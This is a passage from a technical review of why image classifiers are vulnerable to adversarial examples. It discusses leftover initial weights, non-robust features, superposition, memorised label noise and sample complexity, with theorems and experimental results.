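Melamed and colleagues prove that something similar happens in a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units. They assume that the training images lie exactly in a flat subspace that leaves ℓ of the d possible directions unused, and that only the first layer's weights are trained. Every update adds multiples of training images to those weights, so the part of each weight vector that points in the unused directions keeps its starting value. For any image in the subspace, the slope in the unused directions is then very likely to be at least

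√(k·ℓ / (2·m·d)),

where k is the number of hidden units that the image activates. If half the units are active and 93 percent of the directions are unused, as in CIFAR-10 if one counts only the 216 main directions as used, the slope is at least 0.48.

A steep slope at one point does not guarantee a change of class, since the function may bend further on. A second theorem therefore constructs an actual perturbation out of the starting weights. Its direction is the same for every image, and only the length it needs depends on the image. That length is at most

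8√2 × output × (m/k′) × √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active units that push the output towards the other class.

The theorem is of little use for networks of realistic size. With CIFAR-10's dimensions, its conditions allow at most about eight hidden units. If a quarter of them push towards the other class, the guaranteed perturbation length is about 47 times the output, while an image with values around 1 has a length of only 55. The theorem does establish how the two lengths grow. The length of an image increases with the square root of its number of pixel values, whereas the perturbation hardly needs to grow as long as most directions stay unused. Melamed and colleagues regard the limit on hidden units as a weakness of their proof technique.

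They also tested the idea on a three-layer network, using MNIST digits reduced to 32 directions. Smaller starting weights in the first layer made the network harder to attack, both when attacks were limited to the unused directions and when they could use any direction, but had almost no effect on attacks limited to the 32 directions. So in this setting, leftover starting weights cause part of the vulnerability.

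### Weight decay and complete training

Weight decay should remove this kind of vulnerability. At each step it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the decay. The loss offsets this shrinkage for useful weights, but unused weights keep shrinking, and after T steps they are (1 − ηλ)^T of their original size. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0005, only 0.7 percent remains after 100,000 steps, and the perturbation that moved the output by 1.9 then moves it by 0.013.

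Networks trained with weight decay are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 at six strengths of weight decay, the strongest 20 times the weakest. At every strength, they found successful attacks that changed no pixel value by more than 2/255.

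Haldar and colleagues add that leftover weights should stop mattering even without weight decay if training continues long enough. With the logarithmic loss, the useful weights keep growing while the leftover ones stay the same, so the leftover weights' share of the total shrinks towards zero. Real training stops well before that, and Haldar and colleagues accept that starting weights may still matter somewhat in practice.

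Another explanation also attributes vulnerability to spare directions, but for a different reason. It models images as clusters, each with its own slight random offset in every direction, including the spare ones, which otherwise contain no information. In this model, a network with one hidden layer, trained to convergence, provably classifies new images from the clusters correctly. However, the perturbation needed to fool it provably gets smaller as the number of spare directions grows, and shrinks towards zero when measured by the largest change to any single value.

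A small change to the three-pixel example shows why. Suppose the 150,000 spare values in the first image are no longer zero but follow a fixed pattern of 0.005 and −0.005, and the second image has the reverse pattern. The images then differ by 0.01 in each spare value, or about two and a half brightness steps. Weights of 1 and −1 for the first two pixels and zero for all the rest fit both labels and ignore the pattern. But gradient descent that starts from zero finds the shortest weight vector that fits both labels. Its weights are 2/17 and −2/17 for the first two pixels and about ±0.0012 for each spare value, so the pattern contributes 15/17, or 88 percent, of the output for the first image. Reversing the pattern in that image lowers its output from 1 to −0.76.

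The second premise is false here because training did set the slope in the spare directions. It made the slope steep because many tiny differences together separate the two images better than two clearly visible pixels do. No amount of further training would remove this vulnerability, nor would mild weight decay, which favours short weight vectors anyway.

In earlier experiments, removing spare directions did not make classifiers robust, which suggests that these directions are not the whole problem. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain this result, using the example of a classifier for birds and insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. To tell these animals apart, the classifier needs a feature that varies much less, such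 as whether the animal has a beak.

Gradient descent is slow to learn a feature that varies little. The direction in which the data vary most limits the step size, and the loss is flatter in directions where they vary less. If one feature's standard deviation is 100 times another's, learning the one that varies less takes roughly 10,000 times as many steps. Training can therefore reach 100 percent accuracy with a boundary that still runs very close to many images. The proofs cover logistic regression and a two-layer linear network. In experiments, Haldar and colleagues got much more robust models from ordinary training by running it for longer or correcting for the difference in slope. Batch normalisation reduced the gain.

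The labels and the loss together favour a boundary with a wide margin, but training stops before reaching it. This explanation therefore does not depend on the data leaving the choice of boundary open.

### Errors where the data are

The argument from spare directions also implies that adversarial examples lie away from the data. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first titled *Adversarial Spheres*), using artificial data for which the right answer is always known. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere the point is on.

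Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points. The network made no mistakes on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then attacked it with perturbations that moved each point only along its own sphere, so every perturbed point was still a possible data point with the same correct label. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

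High dimension alone explains much of this. Almost all of a 500-dimensional sphere lies close to any equator one draws on it, so even a small region of errors comes near most points. Gilmer and colleagues prove that if a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √500,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With an error rate of 1 percent, the average distance is at most about 0.10. With one error in 10 million, it is at most 0.23. Doubling the measured distance of 0.18 would require an error rate below about 4 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶), whatever the architecture or training method.

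The theorem does not explain why the errors exist in the first place. For that, Gilmer and colleagues used a simpler network whose units square their inputs. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, it places a point z on the inner sphere if

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1,

and it is perfect if every coefficient α lies between 0.59 and 1. A typical point spreads its length fairly evenly over the 500 coordinates, so the sum is close to the average coefficient times the squared radius. Individual coefficients can therefore be badly wrong without causing errors on typical points. When the network trained on a million points, more than 300 of the 500 coefficients fell outside the permitted range. It still made no errors on 20 million new points. An attacker can cause one by rotating a point towards a coordinate whose coefficient is too large or too small.

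In a broad sense this is also under-determination, because a million labelled points constrained the average coefficient but not each one separately. The same network reached a perfect solution when it trained on 50 million points. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network at correct coefficients and trained it on the smaller set, the average loss fell but many coefficients moved out of the correct range.

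Real images are not spread evenly over a high-dimensional surface as the points on these spheres are, and this difference matters for the theorem. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples. The spheres still show that a classifier can have adversarial examples even when the data leave no directions unused.

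### One perturbation for many images

The universal perturbation of Melamed and colleagues pushes many images across the boundary in a single direction. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) looked for a single perturbation that changes the predicted classes of many images, each to a different class chosen in advance. He used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and found the perturbation by ordinary gradient descent on the pixels. For batches of up to about 160 images, every image reached its target class within 200 steps. The largest changes to single pixel values were well above the usual limit of 8/255, so these perturbations are less subtle than standard attacks.

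In a linear classifier, adding the same perturbation to two images changes their class scores by the same amounts, so one perturbation could hardly send 160 images to 160 arbitrary classes. The slopes that Fort exploited must therefore vary greatly from image to image. Fort roughly estimates how many separate class regions surround each image. If a random shift puts an image in its target class one time in 1,000, doing so for 100 images at once requires something like 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, regions to choose from. The estimate assumes that the regions around different images are independent, which nobody has checked.

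Random noise was just as easy to attack as photographs. Fort also trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 once with the true labels and once with shuffled ones. The network with shuffled labels was easier to attack at a given perturbation size, and more images could be changed at once. Leftover starting weights do not obviously predict this, since both networks trained on the same images and so had the same unused directions. A likelier reason is that fitting arbitrary labels requires a more irregular function, as Arpit and colleagues had found. (The next section examines networks that fit only a few wrong labels.)

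Fort could attack fewer images together when he averaged the outputs of several separately trained networks, and the number kept falling as he added networks, up to the ten he tried. Averaging would have made no difference if all the networks had identical weaknesses, so at least some of the irregularities are specific to individual networks.

### Attacks that transfer

A perturbation designed to fool one network often fools another, even if the two have different architectures and separate training sets. This is the best evidence against attributing adversarial examples to arbitrary behaviour in directions the data leave open. In the example with 150,000 unused values, a perturbation designed for one network lowers that network's output by 1.9. A second network with different random starting weights has unrelated slopes in those directions, so the same perturbation typically moves its output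 by only 0.005, much as a shift chosen against one random-feature model hardly affected another.

The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares arbitrary gaps to bugs in a hastily written program that has passed its tests. Two such programs, written separately, seem unlikely to contain the same bug.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the networks share something useful instead. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

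average of y·f(x) > 0,

so that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation of each image. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is called non-robust. The faint pattern in the modified three-pixel example is one, if it also occurs in new images of the same classes. It predicts the label perfectly, but an attacker can reverse it with changes that nobody would notice.

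Ordinary training rewards a feature only for predicting the labels. If faint patterns help, networks will use them, and different networks will tend to find the same ones because the patterns are in the data.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features should predict the labels:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
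2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary trained network classifies it as a cat.
3. Save the perturbed image, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary images with their true labels.

If adversarial perturbations only exploited accidents in the first network, the second network would learn nothing about real cats from them. Ilyas and colleagues chose each target class at random in one version of the experiment and by a fixed rule in the other, so that, for example, the target class for every dog was cat. The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

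| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random target classes | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, target classes set by a rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the more demanding test. Under a fixed rule, the visible shape of a dog predicts the label "cat" throughout the training set, so a network that learned from shape would label ordinary dogs as cats and do worse than chance on the test images. The actual network classified 43.7 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that also applies to ordinary images, and the network learned it even though visible shape also predicted the training labels.

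Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on perturbed images made with a ResNet-50, using the fixed rule. The better an architecture then did on ordinary test images, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 also fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. One would expect this if transfer between networks depends on their learning the same features.

In a separate experiment they tried to remove non-robust features from the data. To represent a given image, they started from an unrelated one and adjusted its pixels until the last layer of features in an adversarially trained network responded as it did to the given image. Ordinary training on the resulting images produced a classifier with good accuracy both on clean images and under attack. When they made the images with an ordinary network instead, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both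 classifiers were trained in the ordinary way, so the difference must come from the images.

None of this proves that all adversarial examples exploit useful features, and Ilyas and colleagues say so in a footnote.

### Replies to the experiment

The journal *Distill* published a set of responses in 2019. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the initial sceptics eventually replicated and extended the findings.

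One concern was that the perturbations might contain faint traces of ordinary visible features. For example, a perturbation that makes a network classify a dog as a cat might add cat-like shape too weak for a person to notice but strong enough for a network to learn from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that with random target classes, robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88 percent accuracy. With the fixed rule, the full visible shape of the original object points to the wrong answer and works against any such traces, so leakage is a less convincing explanation of the 43.7 percent.

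Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples of the arbitrary kind by searching for perturbations that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. Ilyas and colleagues report that a network cannot learn a good classifier from these perturbations. So networks have some weaknesses that other networks don't share and that reflect nothing useful in the data. But Nakkiran had to search for them specifically, whereas the perturbations that ordinary attacks find usually transfer to other networks, and a network can usually learn a good classifier from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) draws the same distinction and reserves the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that do not directly use non-robust features.

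It is also unclear how useful non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested them in other kinds of training, such as filling in hidden parts of an image or matching altered copies of it. Non-robust features that predicted labels well did poorly there, while robust and natural features carried over well. Li and colleagues call non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning that they work within one way of training. They also found that networks trained without labels on robust features were still largely vulnerable to adversarial examples, so removing non-robust features from the data may not be enough to make a network robust.

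### Features that share neurons

More recent work examines whether adversarial examples arise from the way networks store features. A layer with 500 units can have at most 500 directions at right angles to each other. If the network needs more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works because any one image contains only a few of the features, so they seldom interfere with each other.

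When the network reads off the strength of feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ·(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all other features i,

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction. The sum is interference. Suppose that feature j has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 400 others. If an image contains five of those at full strength, the interference is at most 0.5, and a threshold can filter it out. An attacker can instead raise all 400 by 0.05 each. That perturbation has a length of only 1, but it raises the reading for feature j by 400 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2 without touching feature j itself.

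Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 units and varied how often each feature occurred. As features became rarer, superposition increased, and so did vulnerability, apart from one dip. In a variant of the experiment, the correlation between the amount of superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

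Their evidence from real image classifiers is indirect because nobody can count the features in a ResNet-18. Instead, they trained a second network to rebuild the classifier's internal activity from a few entries in a large dictionary. This worked better for more robust ResNets, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. Strong attacks also activated 2.8 times as many dictionary entries in the last stage as clean images did. A weaker, single-step attack raised the number there by only 2 percent, so the increase may result from pushing images very far rather than being a general property of adversarial examples.

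Stevinson and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network has to pass all the evidence through a narrow layer of m units. Because the rule is known, they could check whether a perturbation had really left the correct answer unchanged. They prove that the most efficient perturbation for raising class k above class j is proportional to

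Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ),

where W is the matrix that maps the input to the narrow layer and wₖ is the direction from which the network reads the score for class k. This perturbation also changes the evidence for unrelated classes if their directions overlap with wₖ − wⱼ. Attacks found by gradient descent pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer was as wide as the number of classes, the network gave every class its own direction, and 1,000 attempted attacks all failed.

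The experiment also offers another explanation of transfer. Separately trained networks can share a weakness because the data led them to store features in the same way, even if the perturbation itself corresponds to nothing useful. When the pieces of evidence were independent, the networks arranged their class directions differently and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When the evidence came in linked pairs, 33 percent transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement and 98 percent transferred.

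For real images, Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the overlaps between class directions in the last layer predict how an attack changes the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 for a transformer with a final layer of two units, but 0.16 with ten units. They then removed the narrow layer and varied the weight decay instead.

| Strength of weight decay | Directions that hold 95 percent of the variance in the features | Correlation |
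|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.79 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 0.79 |

Stronger weight decay squeezed the features into fewer directions, so they interfered more. Weight decay may therefore remove leftover starting weights while strengthening another source of vulnerability. However, the correlation measures how closely attacks follow the overlaps between features, not how easily they succeed.

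Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, and say it is still unclear how common the mechanism is in deep networks generally. They cite measurements by Bereska and colleagues in which adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features in use, contrary to what Gorton and Lewis found. The outcome seemed to depend on how hard the task was relative to the size of the network.

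### Where the explanations conflict

Leftover starting weights cannot be the main source of the adversarial examples that ordinary attacks find. These weights differ at random between networks, so attacks that exploit them should not transfer. They also contain no information about the classes, so a second network could not learn to recognise cats from the resulting adversarial examples. Weight decay should also remove them.

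In the non-robust-feature account of Ilyas and colleagues, a feature's fragility depends on the data and on which perturbations count as small. In the shared-neuron account of Stevinson and colleagues, it depends on how the network stores the feature, so the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another. The shared-neuron account also leads to a different interpretation of the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a second network learns from the perturbations because they contain mixtures of useful features that interfere with each other in the first network.

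The CIFAR-10 transformer was still vulnerable to attack with ten units in its last layer, enough for its ten classes, and the overlaps between those classes predicted little about what the attacks did. If interference between classes in the last layer were the main problem, that much room should have made the model much harder to attack, as it did in the artificial task. Most of the transformer's vulnerability probably came from fragile patterns in the images or from interference in earlier layers, which these experiments did not measure.

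### Predictive features that the labels do not choose between

The under-determination claim and the non-robust-feature account are compatible if the labels leave open which features a network uses. In the modified three-pixel example, weights that ignore the faint pattern fit both labels, and so do weights that rely on it for 88 percent of the output. Both sets of weights would also classify new images correctly if the pattern occurs in those images too. Gradient descent from zero always reaches the fragile solution, which relies on the pattern, because its weight vector is shorter. Every network trained this way therefore has the same weakness, and an attack on one works on all of them.

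When the labels don't determine how a network classifies an input, chance or the network's inductive bias can. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is therefore evidence against chance as their source, but not against a shared inductive bias, which can lead nearly all networks to classify the input in the same way.

There is some evidence that the data leave such choices open for real classifiers. Geirhos and colleagues trained the same architecture to rely mostly on texture or mostly on shape, and Teney and colleagues trained models that gave the same answers while using different parts of a picture. Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make images on which ordinary training produced a more robust classifier. In each case the researchers had to add a penalty or change the images to get networks to use different features. Under ordinary training, networks tend to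 use similar features. In the transformers Stevinson and colleagues studied, the pattern of overlaps between classes was very similar across random seeds, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99.

A perturbation can exploit useful features and still move an image off the manifold of natural images. A natural image of a dog has both the shape and the faint patterns of a dog, and no photograph combines a dog's shape with the faint patterns of a cat. The training data therefore do not determine which of the two the network should rely on when they conflict. Stevinson and colleagues likewise expect attacks on overlapping features to produce images outside the natural set, because natural images do not activate features in the combinations that an attacker needs.

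The results of Li and colleagues suggest that networks share these features partly because they are all trained to predict labels. If many classifiers learn a feature that helps little with reconstructing or matching images, the training task may be as much the reason as the images are.

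## How memorised wrong labels create adversarial examples

A wrong label teaches the network an incorrect answer, unlike under-determination, where the labels allow more than one answer. If a training photograph of a frog is labelled "truck", any network that interpolates the training data must classify that photograph as a truck, whatever its architecture or training method. An attacker can then create an adversarial example from any other frog picture that is close enough to the photograph, by changing that picture into the mislabelled one.

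Held-out accuracy may not reveal the adversarial examples that memorised wrong labels create. Sanyal (2021), in *Identifying and Exploiting Structures for Reliable Deep Learning*, describes a classifier that is right about every possible image except the mislabelled training images. A new image is practically never identical to one of those, so the classifier has perfect held-out accuracy, yet every image near a mislabelled training image is open to attack. Smoothness, which usually protects against attack, would make this classifier more vulnerable, because it would then give the wrong answer throughout a small region around each mislabelled image.

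Real networks lose some accuracy when they fit wrong labels, and the size of the loss depends on the data. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* reports that a ResNet could overfit without much harm on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

### When wrong labels expose all the data

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved a theorem about how many training images it takes for wrong labels to make a classifier vulnerable. It concerns two classes and assumes that many of the images fall into clusters:

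- ζ is a finite set of cluster centres, and |ζ| is the number of clusters.
- ρ is the radius of a cluster, which contains all images within that distance of its centre.
- c₁ is a share of all images that the clusters together contain at least.
- c₂ sets a minimum for each cluster, which must contain at least a share c₂/|ζ| of all images.
- η is the probability that a training image has the wrong label, independently of the others.
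- δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails.

All images in a cluster must also belong to the same class. If the number of training images m satisfies

m ≥ |ζ|/(η·c₂) × ln(|ζ|/δ),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an error rate of at least c₁ under attack with perturbations of size up to 2ρ.

Suppose that 100 equally likely clusters cover all the data, so that c₁ and c₂ are both 1, and that 1 percent of the labels are wrong. For 95 percent confidence, the formula requires

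(100/0.01) × ln(100/0.05) = 10,000 × 7.6 = 76,000 training images.

A training image falls into a given cluster and has a wrong label with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The chance that this happens to none of the 76,000 images is about e^(−7.6), or 0.0005. Over 100 clusters, the chance that at least one has no wrong label is therefore at most 5 percent. Two images in the same cluster are at most 2ρ apart, so a perturbation of that size can turn any image in a cluster into one whose wrong label the classifier has memorised. If every cluster contains a wrong label, the classifier's robust accuracy against these perturbations is zero, even if it labels nearly all new images correctly.

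Much of the damage happens with less data. With 10,000 training images, each cluster has one wrong label on average, and about 63 of the 100 clusters have at least one.

More data therefore makes an interpolating classifier easier to attack if the share of wrong labels stays the same. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove something similar for models that predict a number from noisy measurements. Without an attacker, the error can shrink just as fast with more data even if the model fits the noise exactly. But an attacker can move an input to the noisiest training example within reach, where the model reproduces the noise. The error in one measurement is typically about 0.7 standard deviations, while the largest of 100 is typically about 2.7, so more examples within reach make the attack stronger. The harm largely disappears if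 the model fits its targets loosely enough. The proof assumes that inputs are spread over the whole input space, but photographs are not.

### How many clusters real images need

The theorem requires more training images as the number of clusters grows, and covering real images could take an enormous number of clusters. An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. If an attacker may change each by 0.2, dividing every pixel's range into five parts gives 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, small cubes that could serve as clusters. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, give a rougher estimate of 10⁷⁸⁴ training images, whereas MNIST has tens of thousands. Real digits fill only a tiny part of the space, so far fewer clusters might cover most of them, but it is unclear whether suitable clusters exist. In CIFAR-10, images from different classes are about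 as far apart as images from the same class, so clusters would probably mix classes.

Paleka and Sanyal prove a stronger theorem that allows mixed clusters of any density. Take any closed and bounded region C that contains a share μ(C) of all images, and let N be the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover it. If

m ≥ 8N/(μ(C)·η) × ln(2N/δ),

then, again with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the training labels has an error rate of at least μ(C)/4 under attack with perturbations of size up to ρ. The factor of a quarter arises because the proof uses only the more common class, which makes up at least half of the region, and then only the well-filled balls, which contain at least half of that class.

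The new formula is more general, but its guarantee is weaker. In the example with 100 clusters, it requires about 664,000 images and guarantees an error rate of only 25 percent. It still depends on N, so it guarantees nothing for a data set as small as MNIST.

A theorem this general could not be much stronger. Paleka and Sanyal show that if the data are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, and d is large, some classifier can fit 1.01^d labels, including wrong ones, and still resist nearly all small perturbations. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, 1.01^d is about 19 trillion. Training points on such a sphere are so far apart that the neighbourhoods of the wrongly labelled points contain almost none of the data. If wrong labels make real networks vulnerable when they are trained on only 50,000 images, the reason must lie in the structure of the images or in the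 networks' inductive bias.

### Error under attack as label noise rises

To isolate the effect of wrong labels, Sanyal and colleagues built a data set from two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to one or the other, then reversed some of the labels. They trained a network with four fully connected layers until it fitted every label. Adversarial attacks succeeded more often when more labels had been reversed. The two digits look nothing alike, so the task itself gives little reason for a network to be vulnerable to attack.

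Error under attack also rose with the share of wrong labels on the full MNIST data and in tests of three convolutional designs on CIFAR-10. By Paleka and Sanyal's reading of the results, one of these designs, a DenseNet-121, reached 80 percent error under attack with 70 percent of the labels wrong and a perturbation size of 0.001, or with 10 percent wrong and a size of 0.004.

That trade-off does not fit the theorem. If images vary in k directions, the number of balls needed to cover them should grow in proportion to ρ^(−k). A perturbation four times as large would then offset a 4^k-fold reduction in wrong labels. Here it offset a sevenfold reduction, so k would be about 1.4. Even the lowest estimate of k by Haldar and colleagues for CIFAR-10 was 9, so each wrong label seems to expose far more images than the theorem assumes.

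Paleka and Sanyal suggest that inductive bias makes a memorised wrong label affect a wider region off the data manifold than on it. In their example, the data lie along a line, and the network gives the wrong answer in a T-shaped region above each wrong label. On the line, this region is only as wide as the stem of the T, so it hardly affects held-out accuracy. A short distance above the line, it widens into the head of the T, and an attacker can push many correctly labelled points up into it.

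They looked for this shape in small networks trained on 50 points with three coordinates. The label depended on the first coordinate, the third hardly varied, and 10 percent of the labels were wrong. After the networks had fitted all the labels, shifting a point by 0.04 along the third coordinate was enough to change the prediction almost everywhere. Perturbations that didn't change the third coordinate mostly succeeded only near the wrongly labelled points. The result was similar in three runs, though a task with 50 points is very different from classifying photographs.

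If larger networks behave in the same way, a wrong label forces an error at one point, and the data do not determine how far that error extends away from the natural images.

### What adversarial training leaves unfitted

Standard data sets contain wrong labels even before anyone adds noise. Sanyal and colleagues found several in both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Kisel and colleagues found many more in ImageNet. An ordinary network with enough capacity fits these wrong labels along with the correct ones.

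Adversarial training tends not to memorise wrong labels. It requires the network to give the same answer throughout a small region around each training image. When a frog labelled "truck" lies close to correctly labelled frogs, these regions can overlap, and the network cannot satisfy all the labels at once. The loss is usually lower if the network fits the correct labels of the nearby frogs and not the one wrong label. Paleka and Sanyal cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues (2021) that showed this lack of memorisation.

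Adversarial training also fails to fit some correct labels. Sanyal reports that this happens for training images with high label memorisation scores, including images that strongly help an ordinary network classify particular test images. Accuracy on unperturbed images falls in both the training and test sets.

A rare image can look just like a labelling mistake. A correctly labelled photograph of an unusual bird may resemble the aeroplanes in the training set more than the other birds. In the data, it then looks the same as a mislabelled aeroplane, because each is an image labelled "bird" among aeroplanes. A model that fits neither image avoids the harm from the mislabelled aeroplane but, if Feldman's long-tail theory is right, loses accuracy on new pictures of the unusual bird. Adversarial training probably reduces accuracy partly for this reason.

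In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Xu and colleagues tried to separate harmful exceptions from harmless ones. They found that memorising harmless rare images improved accuracy on ordinary pictures but had little effect on robustness. Their method, Benign Adversarial Training, reduces the influence of harmful exceptions and prioritises fitting the harmless ones. This requires telling the two apart, which is hard for an image with no similar images in the data.

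The same survey also cites a suggestion that adversarially trained networks reveal more than ordinary ones about which images they were trained on because they memorise more of those images. Both findings could be true if such a network does not memorise some images but stores more about the rest.

### Human mistakes and random ones

Most of these experiments add wrong labels uniformly at random, which is close to the worst case. Paleka and Sanyal compare random label noise with poisoning, in which an attacker chooses which mislabelled points to put in the training set. They prove that random wrong labels cause at least half as much adversarial error as the best poisoning, provided the perturbation may be twice as large and the training set is larger by a roughly logarithmic factor.

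Human labelling errors are less evenly spread than random errors. Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which three people had labelled each image and the majority label was kept. About 9 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels and about 40 percent of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. The researchers trained ResNet-34 networks until the networks fitted all the labels, then did the same with uniformly random errors at the same rates. On both data sets, the random errors made the networks easier to attack than the human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

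Their explanation is that people mislabel mostly unusual images, and the CIFAR-10 images that people got wrong did have higher memorisation scores than average. A wrong label in the long tail has few neighbours to expose. Suppose that half of all images belong to 10 common kinds and half to 10,000 rare kinds, and that 20 of 1,000 training labels are wrong. If one wrong label exposes all images of its kind, the effect depends on where the errors fall:

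| Where the 20 wrong labels fall | Share of all images exposed |
|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random | About 32 percent |
| Only among the rare kinds | At most 0.1 percent |

In the first case, about 10 of the errors fall among the 10 common kinds and affect 6.4 of those kinds on average. In the second case, each error exposes one kind that makes up 0.005 percent of the data. Another possible reason is that people mostly confuse classes that look alike, so a network may be able to fit their mistakes by moving a boundary slightly. The experiment does not separate these two reasons.

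The experiments with uniform noise therefore probably overstate how much the wrong labels in ordinary data sets contribute to adversarial vulnerability. If human errors in 9 percent of the labels barely changed a CIFAR-10 network's robustness, the much smaller number of errors in the original labels cannot explain much of its vulnerability.

### How much of the vulnerability wrong labels explain

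Sanyal and colleagues say that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust, and they name poorly learned features as another source of vulnerability. Sanyal adds that removing label noise is a necessary step for classifiers that interpolate. That is too strong as a general rule, since the later result about points on a sphere shows that a classifier can fit wrong labels and still be robust.

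The transfer of attacks between networks is also evidence against wrong labels as the main source of adversarial examples. Shared wrong labels could explain transfer between networks trained on the same images, but attacks also transfer between networks trained on separate images, whose individual labelling mistakes differ. Isolated labelling errors also do not easily explain why the networks trained by Ilyas and colleagues learned to recognise real cats from adversarial perturbations.

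Both the theorems and the experiments connect memorised wrong labels to adversarial examples. For wrong labels, then, the 2024 survey by Wei and colleagues is too strong in stating that adversarial attacks "are not obviously related to the memorization mechanism". The claim is more plausible for correctly labelled images that a network has memorised, since fitting a correct label does not force the network to make a mistake.

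A test from July 2026 points the same way. Becker and colleagues attacked the ImageNet transformer they had trained with a penalty on memorising, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255. Accuracy under a standard multi-step attack was 18.0 percent, compared with 16.6 percent without the penalty, and the gains against two other attacks were 0.9 and 1.5 points. But accuracy also rose by 1.5 points on unperturbed images and by 1.1 points on images with random noise. The penalty seems to have made the network slightly more accurate overall, with little or no special protection against attack. The test is only partial because the penalty reduced memorisation without eliminating it.

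When Becker and colleagues corrupted a tenth of ImageNet's training labels, strong weight decay brought the transformer's fit to the wrong labels close to zero. Stevinson and colleagues could still attack their CIFAR-10 transformers at every strength of weight decay they tried. The two experiments used different data and did not match the strengths of weight decay, so they only suggest that a network can remain easy to attack when it has memorised few wrong labels.

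## Whether more data and adversarial training remove the vulnerability

If classifiers are vulnerable to attack because their training data constrain them too little, adding constraints should make them more robust. The simplest way to do this is to collect more labelled images, but robustness can require far more images than ordinary accuracy does.

### How many examples robustness takes

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analyse a model with two classes in which each example is a list of d numbers:

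x = y·θ + noise

The label y is +1 or −1, and θ is a fixed pattern with d entries and length √d, so a typical entry is about 1 in size. The noise in each entry has a standard deviation σ of up to a constant times d^(1/4), so it can be much larger than the pattern. A learner that uses y·x from a single labelled example as its weight vector still classifies at least 99 percent of new examples correctly.

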